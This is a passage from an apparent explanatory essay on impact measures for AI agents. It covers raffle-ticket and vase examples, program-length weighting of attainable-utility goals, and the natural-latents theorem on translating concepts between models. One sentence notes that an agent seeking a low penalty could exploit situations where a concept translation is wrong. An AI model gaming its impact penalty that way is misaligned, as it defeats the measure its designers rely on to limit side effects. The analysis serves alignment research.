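Two models can make the same predictions and still give different values for these distances. Suppose a robot swaps a sealed raffle ticket for another with the same 50% chance of a prize. In one model, the result is already printed inside each ticket. If the results are independent, the old and new tickets differ half the time, so the average distance between the two states is above zero. In the other model, the result is determined only when somebody opens the ticket, so both tickets are in the same state and the distance is 0. A designer can avoid the difference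 in this case by comparing the two probability distributions as wholes, which gives 0 in both models, instead of averaging the distances between individual states.

### Weighting goals by program length

Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility depends less on representation. It uses only predictions of observations, so two models that make the same predictions give the same penalty, even if their hidden states differ. The penalty still depends on the choice of sensors and actions, and on the weights given to the goals.

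Those weights depend on the programming language, or reference machine. If a translator between two languages is at most $c$ bits long in either direction, changing the language changes any weight, and therefore any penalty, by a factor of at most $2^c$.

Adjusting the penalty weight could cancel a factor that was the same for every goal, but $2^c$ is only an upper limit, and the actual factor can differ between goals. Suppose smashing a vase lowers attainable utility by 0.5 only for a goal about the vase, and moving a chair lowers it by 0.5 only for a goal about the chair.

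| Language | Vase goal | Chair goal | Action with the larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 22 bits | Smashing the vase, by a factor of 4 |
| B | 25 bits | 22 bits | Moving the chair, by a factor of 8 |

Each length changes by at most five bits, but the order reverses. Dividing every penalty by the penalty for making a paperclip, as Turner proposed, can't restore the original order.

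The limit guarantees that two actions keep their order only if the larger penalty is more than $2^{2c}$ times the smaller, because the smaller could rise by a factor of $2^c while the larger falls by the same factor. If the translator takes 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), then $c = 100$ and the penalties must differ by a factor of about $10^{60}$.

Armstrong had wondered whether program length could at least rule out grue. One commenter on *green emeralds grue diamonds* replied that simplicity depends on the agent judging it. If an agent had an internal lamp that occasionally changed colour, grue and bleen would be its simplest categories. A designer could choose a language in which ordinary objects have short descriptions, but the choice of vocabulary would then be built into the language.

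### Variables that another model is sure to contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts exist in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as photographs of a room taken from the left and from the right. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible pair of photographs, but they may explain the photographs with completely different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latents might be solid objects and Bob's particles.

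Two conditions matter for a latent $\Lambda$:

- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, the photographs are independent of each other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. In other words, $\Lambda$ explains everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either photograph alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

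A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is close to being one. Measuring any sizeable part of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant parts are nearly independent.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

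Given Bob's latent, the two photographs are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent. Since they are always equal, neither can vary once we know Bob's latent, so Alice's latent is fixed. For the converse, Bob could use either photograph as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each photograph determines it.

The first half of the proof doesn't need Alice's variable to satisfy mediation. This is useful for an impact measure because "the vase is whole" doesn't explain everything two photographs of a room have in common. If both photographs show the vase's condition, any latent that fully explains what they have in common must determine whether the vase is whole, even in a model that contains only particles. This is the best available answer to the worry that a penalty's variables will be lost when an AI changes its model of physics. However,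 the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it in the new model.

The guarantee depends on which observations the designer chooses. If a sofa hides the vase from the right-hand camera, Bob can use the right-hand photograph as his latent, and nobody can tell from it whether the vase is whole. For the guarantee to cover carbon monoxide, the designer would need two detectors. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately.

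The theorem also covers cases where its conditions hold only approximately, as they usually do in practice. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether most flips were heads, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually agree, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median. The theorem implies that somebody who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median. If a variable such as "the vase is whole" is true half the time, 0.12 bits is about the uncertainty that remains when a translation of it is wrong one time in sixty. But this is an average over situations, weighted by the probabilities the models assign to them, and an agent looking for a low penalty might seek out situations where the translation is wrong.

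The assumption of shared predictions is the most restrictive, because agents usually change their models to predict better. The predictions have to match only for the chosen observations, so a robot that learns chemistry may still predict the same photographs of vases. But the guarantee doesn't cover situations that the shared predictions rule out. Suppose every vase in those predictions is either undamaged, watertight and original, or none of these. If the robot then glues a broken vase back together, the theorem doesn't determine which of the three properties the penalty should follow.

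When Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels. Total variation and KL divergence don't depend on labels. If the two models also assign the same effects to the agent's actions, they give the same value for either divergence between the latent's distributions with and without an action. An impact measure based on such a divergence is therefore independent of the choice among models with the same predictions, provided the designer has already chosen the observations.

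The natural latent does not settle the dispute about the greenhouse. If the observations are two photographs of the control panel, the natural latent is the combined setting of all three switches, and the ordinary and matching vocabularies describe its eight possible values equally well. A designer could single out the heater by using readings from two thermometers as the observations instead.

Total variation also doesn't measure how much each change matters, because it ignores how far apart two states are. Warming the greenhouse by one degree can score the same as setting it on fire. The designer has to supply a distance between temperatures to make the fire count for more.
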